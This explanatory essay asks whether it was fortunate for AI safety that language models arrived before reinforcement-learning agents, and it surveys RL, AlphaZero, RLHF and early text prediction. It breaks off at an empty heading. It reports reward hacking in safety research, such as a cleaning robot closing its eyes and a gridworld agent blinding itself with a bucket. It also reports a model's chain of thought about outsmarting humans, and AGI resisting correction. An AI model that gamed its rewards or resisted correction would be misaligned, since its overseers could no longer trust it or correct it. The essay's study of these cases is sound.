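# Did we get lucky that language models came before reinforcement-learning agents?

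## What is the claim that we got lucky with language models?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one piece at a time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Systems built this way have led general-purpose AI since about 2022. In the 2010s, many people who worried about advanced AI instead expected the first general system to be either an agent that had learned to win by trial and error, like the game-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind, or a learner modelled on the brain.

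The luck claim is that humanity was fortunate, for safety, that language models arrived before reinforcement-learning agents. Safety here mostly means alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work a person can, because a sufficiently capable AGI with the wrong goals might resist correction and, at worst, kill everyone.

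### Who makes the claim

*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* (2026), a short post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, opens with the sentence "We got lucky in a lot of ways with the LLM paradigm." Its reasons include the models' early command of language and their dependence on scarce computing power. Most of the replies that address the argument accept much of it. One commenter agrees with the specific points but objects that neural networks are unusually opaque and that older, hand-written AI would be easier to analyse. Another largely agrees but adds that humanity has been "equally unlucky" in the circumstances of the push for AGI, since developers working at this pace could botch even an easy problem.

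Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), a news article about researchers who have grown calmer, gives the fullest short statement of the contrast with game-playing agents. As late as 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in AI, were debating whether anyone could get a machine to understand human values. One of the leading systems of the day, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, had mastered Go by playing millions of simulated games against itself, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has noted that it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system what people value. Training on human text changed the problem, because models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from it, as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes.

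The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten, makes the claim most explicitly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he named two "real gifts": the technology learned to imitate human values and reasoning from human data, and it is not an agent by default. He said it was built this way because that was easiest, not for the sake of safety. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he contrasted language models with game-playing systems, which had no information about human values. Language models, he said, have been trained on more writing about those values than any person has read, and the remaining difficulty is to make the models care about them.

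Some researchers have changed their plans or their estimates. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models learn what is good and bad from their initial training on text, and that later training pushes them towards the good fairly easily. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) describes a similar change of mind over about five years and attributes it mainly to the properties of language models and to progress in aligning them.

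A lowered estimate shows that language models turned out better than the estimator had expected. It is much weaker evidence about how a descendant of AlphaGo Zero would have turned out, since nobody has one to examine. Garriga-Alonso is also calm for reasons that have little to do with human text. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because new models are expensive and improve on the old ones by small steps.

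The calmer researchers do not think the work is over either. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but still gives the warning in its title. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. The public mood was not calm by the autumn. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post, viewed over 110 million times, that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our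 lives". Coxon's charge concerns the companies' conduct, so a person could accept it and still think that we got lucky with language models.

### Reinforcement learning and AlphaZero

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. In the standard description, at each step the learner is in some state, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward, r, which is a number. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

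In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody tells the learner which of its forty moves won the game, so it has to play enough games for the good moves to stand out from the bad ones. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains that this is why such a system may play the same game in simulation millions of times.

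An agent that plays millions of games needs an opponent, and in self-play it improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind moved to pure self-play in stages. The original AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Planning in LLMs*, it combined networks trained on given examples with a network trained by reinforcement learning, and used search to plan ahead. The examples for its first networks were moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in the 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned without human games. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Its training is a loop of four steps.

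1. The network takes a position and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each legal move. The other is v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. At the start the network's adjustable numbers are random, so both outputs are worthless.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead from the position. It follows hundreds of simulated lines of play, favouring moves that have led to good estimates so far, and also moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. At the end of each line the network estimates the new position, and the search counts that estimate for or against every move on the way there. Good moves attract more visits. The share of visits that each move receives is therefore a second set of probabilities, q, and because q comes from looking ahead while p is only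 a first impression, q is usually the better guide.
3. The program picks a move according to q, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game is over. The result, z, is 1, 0 or −1. There is no other reward.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to q. In symbols, it reduces (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) over positions from a great many games. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the network's numbers small.) The improved network then goes back to the first step, where its better proposals make the next round of search stronger.

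People supply only the rules of the game and the design of the program, and the loop makes whatever wins more probable. Ord worries about teaching values to such a system. Suppose the game has figures on a screen who shoot at one another. He told 80,000 Hours that it is not clear that a system trained on this game is doing anything like killing as people understand it, rather than making a move, like taking a knight in chess. A designer who wanted the agent to care about the difference would have to write it into the reward, which is a single number.

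The skill the loop produces is also very narrow. AlphaZero could play only three games, none of which involved chance or hidden information. Ord guesses that language models are thousands of times more general. Popular Science reports on a paper in which Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argue that even small changes to a game's design can wreck the performance of a system that was superhuman at the original. This narrowness matters because the luck claim compares language models with a dangerous agent that has general intelligence, and no one has ever built an AlphaZero like that.

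### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first. Developers give the network a stretch of text, say four words, and it assigns a probability to every possible fifth word. They then adjust its parameters to make the word that came next slightly more probable. (The unit is really a token, which is a word or part of a word.) Training reduces −log P(next word | words so far), averaged over all the text, which Ord put at something like a trillion words in 2024. At every step the correct answer is the word some person wrote, and there is no opponent or reward for winning. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), describe this as compressing enormous quantities of text. They liken the product to the oral tradition behind Homer's epics, which gave singers a stock of characters and situations for each new performance.

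The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. This makes it awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Developers therefore put it through a second stage, post-training, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They often start by training it to imitate examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then applies the framework of states and rewards to text. The state is the conversation so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model itself. No fixed rule determines which of two letters of condolence is better, so people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If R(A) is the score it gives to answer A, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers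 A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), which rises as A's score rises relative to B's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model that optimises hard against it will find answers that score well without being what people like.

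Current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model works through a mathematics or coding problem in text, called its chain of thought, and a program then checks the answer or runs the code. The model receives a reward only if the result is correct, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. As in chess, the reward depends only on the result, and no person has to approve the steps in between.

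This is much closer to AlphaZero than anything in pretraining is, and one research team has closed most of the remaining gap. *Absolute Zero*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, describes a method in which a single model invents coding and mathematics tasks for itself and learns to solve them, without any data curated by people. The team flagged some "uh-oh moments", including a small model's chain of thought about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". But the learner started as a pretrained language model, and it could write about outsmarting people because it had read so much human writing.

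The three kinds of training entered general use in the same order. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) to 2017, RLHF and chatbots to 2022, and chain of thought to 2024. Within the training of a single model, pretraining always comes first, but some developers run the checkable tasks before the human feedback and others mix the two. Leike writes that reinforcement learning has become "a much bigger deal" since 2022. Developers now apply it, in growing amounts, to networks already trained on a large body of text, so the claim that language models came before RL agents does not mean that reinforcement learning stopped in the meantime.

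### Three claims in one word

"We got lucky with language models" combines three claims: language models are easier to align than reinforcement-learning agents would have been, those agents might well have come first, and nobody brought about the better outcome on purpose. Ord's remark about gifts includes at least the first and third claims, and it can naturally be read as including the second. Any one of the three could be false while the other two are true.

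Whether we got lucky depends partly on how much pretraining shapes a model's goals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model" and that post-training matters much more. If that is right, a language model that has been through enough reinforcement learning might end up with much the same goals as an agent never trained on text. Even if language models came first by accident, it would then hardly matter. The answer also depends on what language models are compared with. The LessWrong commenter who complained that they are opaque was comparing them with hand-written AI. The complaint has force there, but not against an agent like AlphaZero, which is also a neural network and just as hard to interpret.

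Ord's own explanation casts some doubt on the separate claim that things could easily have gone the other way. If training on text was by far the easiest route to a general system, then companies in search of one were always likely to take it, and the world was never close to getting the other kind of agent first. That would still be good news, but of a kind Ord distinguishes when discussing climate change. Cuts in emissions have lowered the risk, while the finding that the climate is less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon has shown that the danger was always smaller than people feared. Language models may be a discovery of this second sort. (Some critics go further and say that the old theory of the danger was simply mistaken.) Serious researchers do still believe in other routes. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that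 a handful have left the leading companies to pursue alternatives, including pure reinforcement learning. Their bets are decent evidence that such a system could come next, but do little to show that it could have come first, since these researchers have billions of dollars and nearly a decade of further progress that nobody had in 2017.

Finally, suppose the outcome was better than a real alternative, but people had chosen language models because they were safer. Those people would then deserve credit, and "luck" would be the wrong word. Ord denies that this happened, and he seems right about pretraining, which companies scaled up because it worked. RLHF, however, has roots in alignment research. Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Leike and Amodei, published an early and influential version in 2017 as a way to convey goals too complicated to write down as a reward function. They were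 working on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, the systems we were supposedly lucky to avoid, and they tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It later helped turn base models into usable assistants.

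## What kind of AI did people expect before 2019?

In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues tested RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, which were ordinary test-beds at the time. From about 2015 to 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies that talked most openly about building AGI, described it as an agent that learns from reward, and the best-known papers on AI safety were about agents of this kind. Other people expected emulated brains, programs that rewrite their own code, or no single agent at all. Texts written at the time are the best evidence of what people expected, since anyone looking back now knows how things turned out.

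### From Atari to StarCraft

In 2013, researchers at DeepMind, then a small London company, trained a neural network to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network received only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score and a list of the possible joystick moves (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

Their network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. (This Q is unrelated to AlphaZero's q.) The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it is better. Each move brings a reward, r, and a new situation, s′. The old estimate should equal r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ,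 so training reduces the squared difference between the two. At first the value of the next action is only a guess, but the reward is real, so over millions of frames the estimates improve for the moves that score and then for the earlier moves that set them up.

Using the same design and training settings for every game, the method beat earlier programs at six of seven games and a human expert at three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) extended it to 49 games, and the agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so the ball would bounce around behind the wall. It made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires much longer plans. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers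 did not report success across the full set of 57 Atari games until 2020.

DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a new network for each, so each network learned only one game. Mnih and his colleagues still tied the result to "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) looked forward to asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. People now ask language models for that sort of help.

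DeepMind's AlphaGo made reinforcement learning famous by beating Lee Sedol in March 2016, and AlphaGo Zero's success in October 2017 suggested that human examples were unnecessary. After three days of self-play, the new program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that it was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding and the search for new materials. Outside the company, Quanta Magazine covered the result under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). DeepMind celebrated freedom from human data, whereas people who now feel lucky are mostly grateful that the first general systems depended on such data.

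Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues announced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of the 100 games they played. As with Atari, "general" in the title describes the algorithm, and the team trained a separate AlphaZero for each game.

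The next targets were video games in which the player cannot see everything the opponent does and has to plan over many minutes. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the battle game Dota 2, learned through self-play. It lost to professional teams in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in matches that the company revealed in January 2019, and Vinyals and colleagues reported later that year that it had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league. StarCraft II was the most complicated game that any AI had mastered by then, and DeepMind went back to human data for it. The company first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, then had it compete against a league of other versions of itself. Both systems needed more computing than most organisations could afford, and each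 could play only one game.

### What DeepMind and OpenAI said they were building

Silver (2015) summarized this expectation as "AI = RL" in his conference slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Under a later heading he added, "We seek a single agent which can solve any human-level task". In a 2016 tutorial he changed the equation to "AI = RL + DL", where DL is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. People exaggerate on slides, and Silver specialized in reinforcement learning. But Silver (2016), in a post also called *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was speaking for DeepMind when he wrote that its goal was to create artificial agents with human levels of performance and generality, which learn for themselves how to gain the greatest long-term reward.

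There was a theory behind this. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a definition of intelligence: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. However, a big collection of varied games works as a rough substitute, and the 2015 Atari paper cites Legg and Hutter at the point where it mentions general artificial intelligence. On this definition, doing well at more and more games simply is becoming more intelligent.

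OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in December 2015, adopted nearly the same definition. In a statement of its technical goals, which Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman signed, OpenAI (2016) promised a measure of how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". OpenAI added the words about the user, which bring alignment into the definition. The statement set out three projects: a robot that does basic housework, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that can solve a wide variety of games.

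The language project sounds most like ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification if the request was ambiguous. But the founders wrote that there were not yet any promising algorithms for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. They treated language as one more skill for an agent to learn, like housework, and didn't suggest that learning to predict text might also teach it most of the others.

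An agent trained by trial and error makes its own data by acting, so it needs an environment to act in. Course slides from Virginia Tech list the usual reasons for choosing games: they are complex and diverse, they easily produce more data, and they come with a meaningful reward. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). He pointed to Facebook's tools for training agents on StarCraft, DeepMind's partnership with the maker of StarCraft II, and Microsoft's conversion of Minecraft into a training ground. DeepMind also stressed the importance of good training environments for agents in its review of 2016. Clark had an interest in making this claim, because OpenAI was launching such a platform that day, but the other companies' projects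 show that the idea was not OpenAI's alone.

### OpenAI's Universe

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which an AI agent would use a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted to develop a single agent that could use its past experience to quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments, "which would be a major step towards general intelligence".

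OpenAI thought that existing agents were too narrow. AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go, but it couldn't learn another board game from an explanation of the rules. Researchers started their agents from scratch on every task and let them "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI proposed training one agent on a very wide range of tasks in games and on websites, so that it would pick up knowledge of the world and reusable ways of solving problems. Pretraining on text works for much the same reason, since it gives a model wide experience before it takes on particular tasks.

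Each program ran on a remote desktop, which sent the agent images of the screen up to 60 times a second and received its key presses and mouse movements, so almost any existing software could become a training environment without changes to its code. The first release had about a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and 80 small office-like tasks, such as clicking a particular button or replying to a message in a mock e-mail program. Companies including Microsoft Studios and Valve gave permission to use more of their games.

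Rewards were harder to provide than screen images. OpenAI had to train a separate neural network to read the score off the display, and only about 100 of the 1,000 browser games in the release had a working reward. In one early success, an agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and played it far better than people could. But trial and error struggled on some of the browser tasks, which OpenAI solved by training agents to imitate recorded human demonstrations. An agent that presses keys at random will sometimes hit the ball in Pong, but it will almost never book a flight, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from.

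OpenAI soon replaced Universe with Retro, a library of old console games. The notice announcing this on the code repository, OpenAI's *universe*, gives no reason. One practical problem described in the documentation was that Universe ran in real time. An agent could not take "thinking breaks" while it worked out its next move, and network delays added to the difficulty. An emulated console game can pause until the agent acts. Retro was more convenient for research, but it was also a retreat from the idea of an agent that could use any program.

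Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, gave a fuller explanation in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that Universe came "way too early" because the rewards were too sparse for an agent that began by pressing keys at random, and the agent lacked the knowledge that a network gets from pretraining on text. He pointed out that developers now train computer-using agents by starting from a language model. He was speaking nine years later, when he knew what had since worked. OpenAI's launch post supports his point about sparse rewards, but it contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI in 2016 thought the agents needed a language model.

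### Safety research written for agents

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did more than any other paper to make the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and each of its five problems is a way for the robot to go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, and nobody thought to put vases in the reward.
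- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
- It has to decide what to do with a stray mobile phone, although its owner has no time to check every item it throws away.
- It experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learns its habits in an office and then applies them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and his colleagues named the increasing promise of reinforcement learning as one of the trends that made their work urgent. They also noted that some of the problems they described make sense only for an agent that acts on its surroundings.

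*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released in November 2017, turned problems like these into tests, using eight small games played on a board of squares. In four of them, the reward matches what the designers want, and the test is whether the agent copes with difficulties such as changed surroundings. In the other four, the reward leaves out something the designers care about, and a separate score, which the agent never sees, measures how well it did by their standards. In one of these, the agent waters tomatoes and gets a reward for each one that looks watered. If it steps on a certain square, it puts a bucket on its head, and every tomato looks watered to it. An agent that maximises its reward will stay on that square while the tomatoes dry out and its hidden score falls. Leike and his colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning agents, and neither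 could solve the games satisfactorily.

A year later Leike was the first author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan built on the RLHF experiments. Its central question is how to create agents that behave as their users intend. The plan was to train an agent with RLHF and then use it to help people judge the work of a more capable one. For example, a person who cannot assess the design of a computer chip might have assistant agents estimate its speed and heat output. The plan also allows for writing tasks, such as a fantasy novel, but the writer is still an agent maximising a learned reward.

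These papers show what safety researchers studied, which is not quite the same as what they predicted. Researchers tend to work on what they can run experiments on. In 2016 language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, so testing whether one had good intentions would have taught researchers little. Amodei and his colleagues also presented their list as problems with machine learning in general, and several of those problems apply to language models with little change.

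### Other pictures of AGI

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and three colleagues argued that AI researchers should look to the brain for new algorithms and for reassurance that existing ones were on the right track. Their examples included memory for particular events, attention, and learning new skills without losing old ones. At DeepMind, this brain-inspired work and reinforcement learning were close to being one research programme. Mnih and his colleagues had compared the Atari agent's learning signal to the activity of dopamine neurons, and had modelled its replay of stored experiences during training on what the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, seems to do during rest.

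In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, supposed that the first human-level machines would be copies of particular people. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell behaves, and run the whole model on a computer. He thought this would probably happen within the next century or so and before anyone wrote a comparable AI by hand. Such machines would have had human motives from the start, and more directly than language models do.

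The group with the longest record of worrying about AGI was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000 under another name. Yudkowsky's early writing is about "seed AI", a hand-designed program that understands its own workings well enough to improve them, then uses the improved version to find further improvements. Its designers would need real insight into how thinking works, and trial and error had little role in MIRI's early picture. By 2016 MIRI had a second research agenda, for systems built with machine learning.

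In a 2016 essay on "prosaic" AI, Christiano asked readers to take seriously the possibility that researchers might reach AGI by scaling up existing techniques, without any new insight into intelligence. They would then have to align it with no better understanding of intelligence than they had at the time. He was right that no new theory was needed, and of the forecasts in this section, his looks best today. But when he sketched how it might happen, he suggested a large neural network with added memory and attention, trained by a variant of reinforcement learning to think at a human level. He still thought that most of the learning might come from reward.

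Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that AI would take the form of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019), he proposed that it would grow as a collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation, circuit design or the development of new services. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could do, without any part of the collection having long-term goals in the world. Drexler accepted reinforcement learning as a way to produce a service but rejected the assumption that a system trained with rewards must go on to seek them. Language models are much broader than the services he described, though a chatbot that answers a request and stops resembles those services more than it resembles a game-playing agent.

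Drexler is also a useful source on what most researchers expected, because he was arguing against it. He opened by complaining that studies of superintelligence typically imagine a rational agent that pursues some measure of value. That category is wider than reinforcement-learning agents. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most influential book on the subject, applies its main arguments to almost any agent with goals, however it is built, and treats brain emulation as a serious alternative route.

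### How widely did people agree?

Before the Atari results, the field was far from a consensus on how human-level AI would be built. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI researchers and theorists about which approaches might contribute most to it. Respondents could choose more than one approach from a list that did not name reinforcement learning. Just under half picked cognitive science, about two in five neural networks, and a little under a third brain emulation.

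Expectations narrowed after that, mostly in and around the companies producing the results. Karpathy remembers two to four years when "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games", which he now calls a misstep. He worked at OpenAI, and "everyone" is an exaggeration, but Clark's 2016 list of rival platforms shows why it felt that way. Karpathy also says he was suspicious of games even then and wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. OpenAI's launch post is consistent with this, since it credits him with the browser tasks. But his alternative at the time was still an agent that learned from reward, using web pages instead of games.

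Some prominent people publicly disagreed. The week Universe launched, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said at the field's main conference that if intelligence were a cake, learning from unlabelled data would be the cake and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI's Brockman argued for taking AGI seriously based on the progress of deep learning in general since 2012. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, the same month it introduced OpenAI Five.

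For perhaps four years, a reinforcement-learning agent was the leading guess among the people trying to build AGI, and a common working assumption among those trying to make it safe. It was never the only guess, and the people who held it generally didn't think they could get there by making AlphaZero bigger. OpenAI conceded in its launch post for Universe that an agent able to solve it was "far outside the reach of current techniques". The opinion of DeepMind and OpenAI matters more to the luck claim than a survey average, because they had the money and staff to act on it. OpenAI in particular pursued reinforcement-learning agents until it found something that worked better. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* records the end of the household-robot project. By then, the company's leaders reportedly saw a very large model trained on text, images and other data as the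 most promising path to AGI.

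## Could the rise of language models have been foreseen before GPT-2?

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, wrote far more fluently than most people expected of a machine, but its ingredients were mostly old. Researchers had been building programs that predict text for decades. By the end of 2017, they had published good evidence that such programs learn useful ideas while learning to predict text, and that they improve steadily with more data. This matters to whether we got lucky, because an outcome that informed people could foresee is harder to call luck.

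To foresee the whole outcome, someone would have had to forecast that predicting text would produce general skill, that it would do so before reinforcement-learning agents got there, and that the resulting systems would be easy to steer. Nearly all the evidence published before 2019 bears on the first of these forecasts.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in which people guessed a text one character at a time. In one version, the subject saw 100 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and kept guessing the next one until the guess was right. Let pᵣ be the share of characters that took r guesses. Shannon proved that H, the average information in each character, measured in bits, lies within these limits:

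Σ r(pᵣ − pᵣ₊₁) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ pᵣ log₂(1/pᵣ).

The upper limit is the amount of information in the list of guess counts. An identical twin who always made the same guesses as the subject could rebuild the text from that list alone, so the text can't contain more information than the list does. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A character picked at random from the 26 letters and the space would carry about 4.75 bits. People can therefore predict most of written English, using what they know about spelling, grammar and the world.

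A computer can play the same game. If a program gives probability p to the character that comes next, it can store that character in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a better predictor makes smaller files. Developers now minimise the same quantity, log₂(1/p), in pretraining, apart from the choice of units. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the programmer Matt Mahoney argued that compressing text as well as possible is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a judge that it is human. A perfect predictor would give each possible reply the probability that a person would make it at that point in the conversation. It could then choose its own replies with those probabilities, and the judge would be unable to tell it from a person.

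In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Mahoney called modelling text "AI-hard" and said that solving it would also solve speech recognition and translation. The same year Marcus Hutter, who had worked with Shane Legg on a formal definition of intelligence, offered €50,000 in prizes for compressing a sample of English Wikipedia, the first 100 million bytes of that spring's copy (Mahoney, *About the Test Data*, 2006).

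Mahoney's argument is sound, but it is about a perfect predictor and doesn't show how close a real program has to get before it becomes intelligent. Prediction scores from the time didn't settle this either. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a 1996 statistical model that needed only 1.22 bits per character, already within Shannon's range for people, yet that model could not have held a conversation. The Hutter Prize, a contest meant to encourage language modelling, also counted the program that unpacks the file as part of an entry's size. The file was only 100 million bytes, so including a model of hundreds of billions of bytes would always make an entry larger than the original file. The rule therefore excluded the large models that later succeeded.

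### Language models from 2003 to 2016

For a long time the standard language model counted how often short runs of words occur in a body of text. It was little help with runs of words that weren't in that text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues published a neural network that learned a list of numbers for each word while learning to predict the next word. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers, so a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom helped the network predict sentences about dogs running in rooms. The larger of their two experiments used about 14 million words of news.

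In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to predict text one character at a time, using eight graphics processors for five days. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read text in order and kept a running summary of what it had read. It learned to spell and to close brackets it had opened long before, although its sentences made little sense. The researchers ended their paper by suggesting that with billions of connections, brute force alone might be enough to do much better. This is as close as anyone came to forecasting GPT-3 so early. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, which built GPT-3.

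Andrej Karpathy made the same kind of network popular in May 2015 with an essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of recurrent networks. His networks imitated Shakespeare, Wikipedia articles and the source code of the Linux operating system, and one of them had a unit that switched on inside quotation marks. Also in 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google trained a network to predict text, then trained it further on a particular task, such as sorting reviews. It did better than the same network trained on the task from scratch. GPT-1 used the same method three years later.

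In February 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google showed how much language models could still gain from size. Their large recurrent network cut the best perplexity for a single model on a standard collection of about a billion words from 51.3 to 30.0. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words.

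### The sentiment neuron

Better prediction was useful for speech recognition and translation, but Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wrote in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that it was not clear whether such a low-level task could teach a network high-level ideas. They tested this at OpenAI with sentiment, or whether a piece of writing is favourable.

Researchers trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took four graphics processors about a month. The network learned to predict each character from a running summary of the preceding text, made up of 4,096 numbers that it updated after every character. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable during this training. The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the trained network and taught a simple classifier to judge from the summary whether each review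 was favourable. On a standard set of movie-review sentences, the classifier got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. It beat every earlier result even when trained on only a few hundred labelled examples.

Radford and colleagues found that the classifier relied almost entirely on one of the 4,096 numbers. On full-length film reviews, it was right 92.3% of the time using that number alone and 92.9% of the time using all 4,096. Holding the number at a positive value also made the network write glowing reviews, and holding it at a negative value made it write complaints, although some included a kind word.

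The network probably learned to track a reviewer's mood because mood helps predict the next words. The result mattered because training on prediction alone had produced a useful concept that a person would recognise, which suggested that it might produce others.

But the paper also contained several reasons for scepticism. On reviews of businesses, the network's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and an older method based on counting phrases did slightly better. The network was also poor at judging whether two picture captions meant roughly the same thing. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect more from a network trained only on product reviews, and they proposed a larger model and a wider mix of text. GPT-2, on which Radford was the lead author, fits that description. But a reader in 2017 could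 just as reasonably have concluded that training a network to predict reviews teaches it only about reviews.

### The Hestness curves

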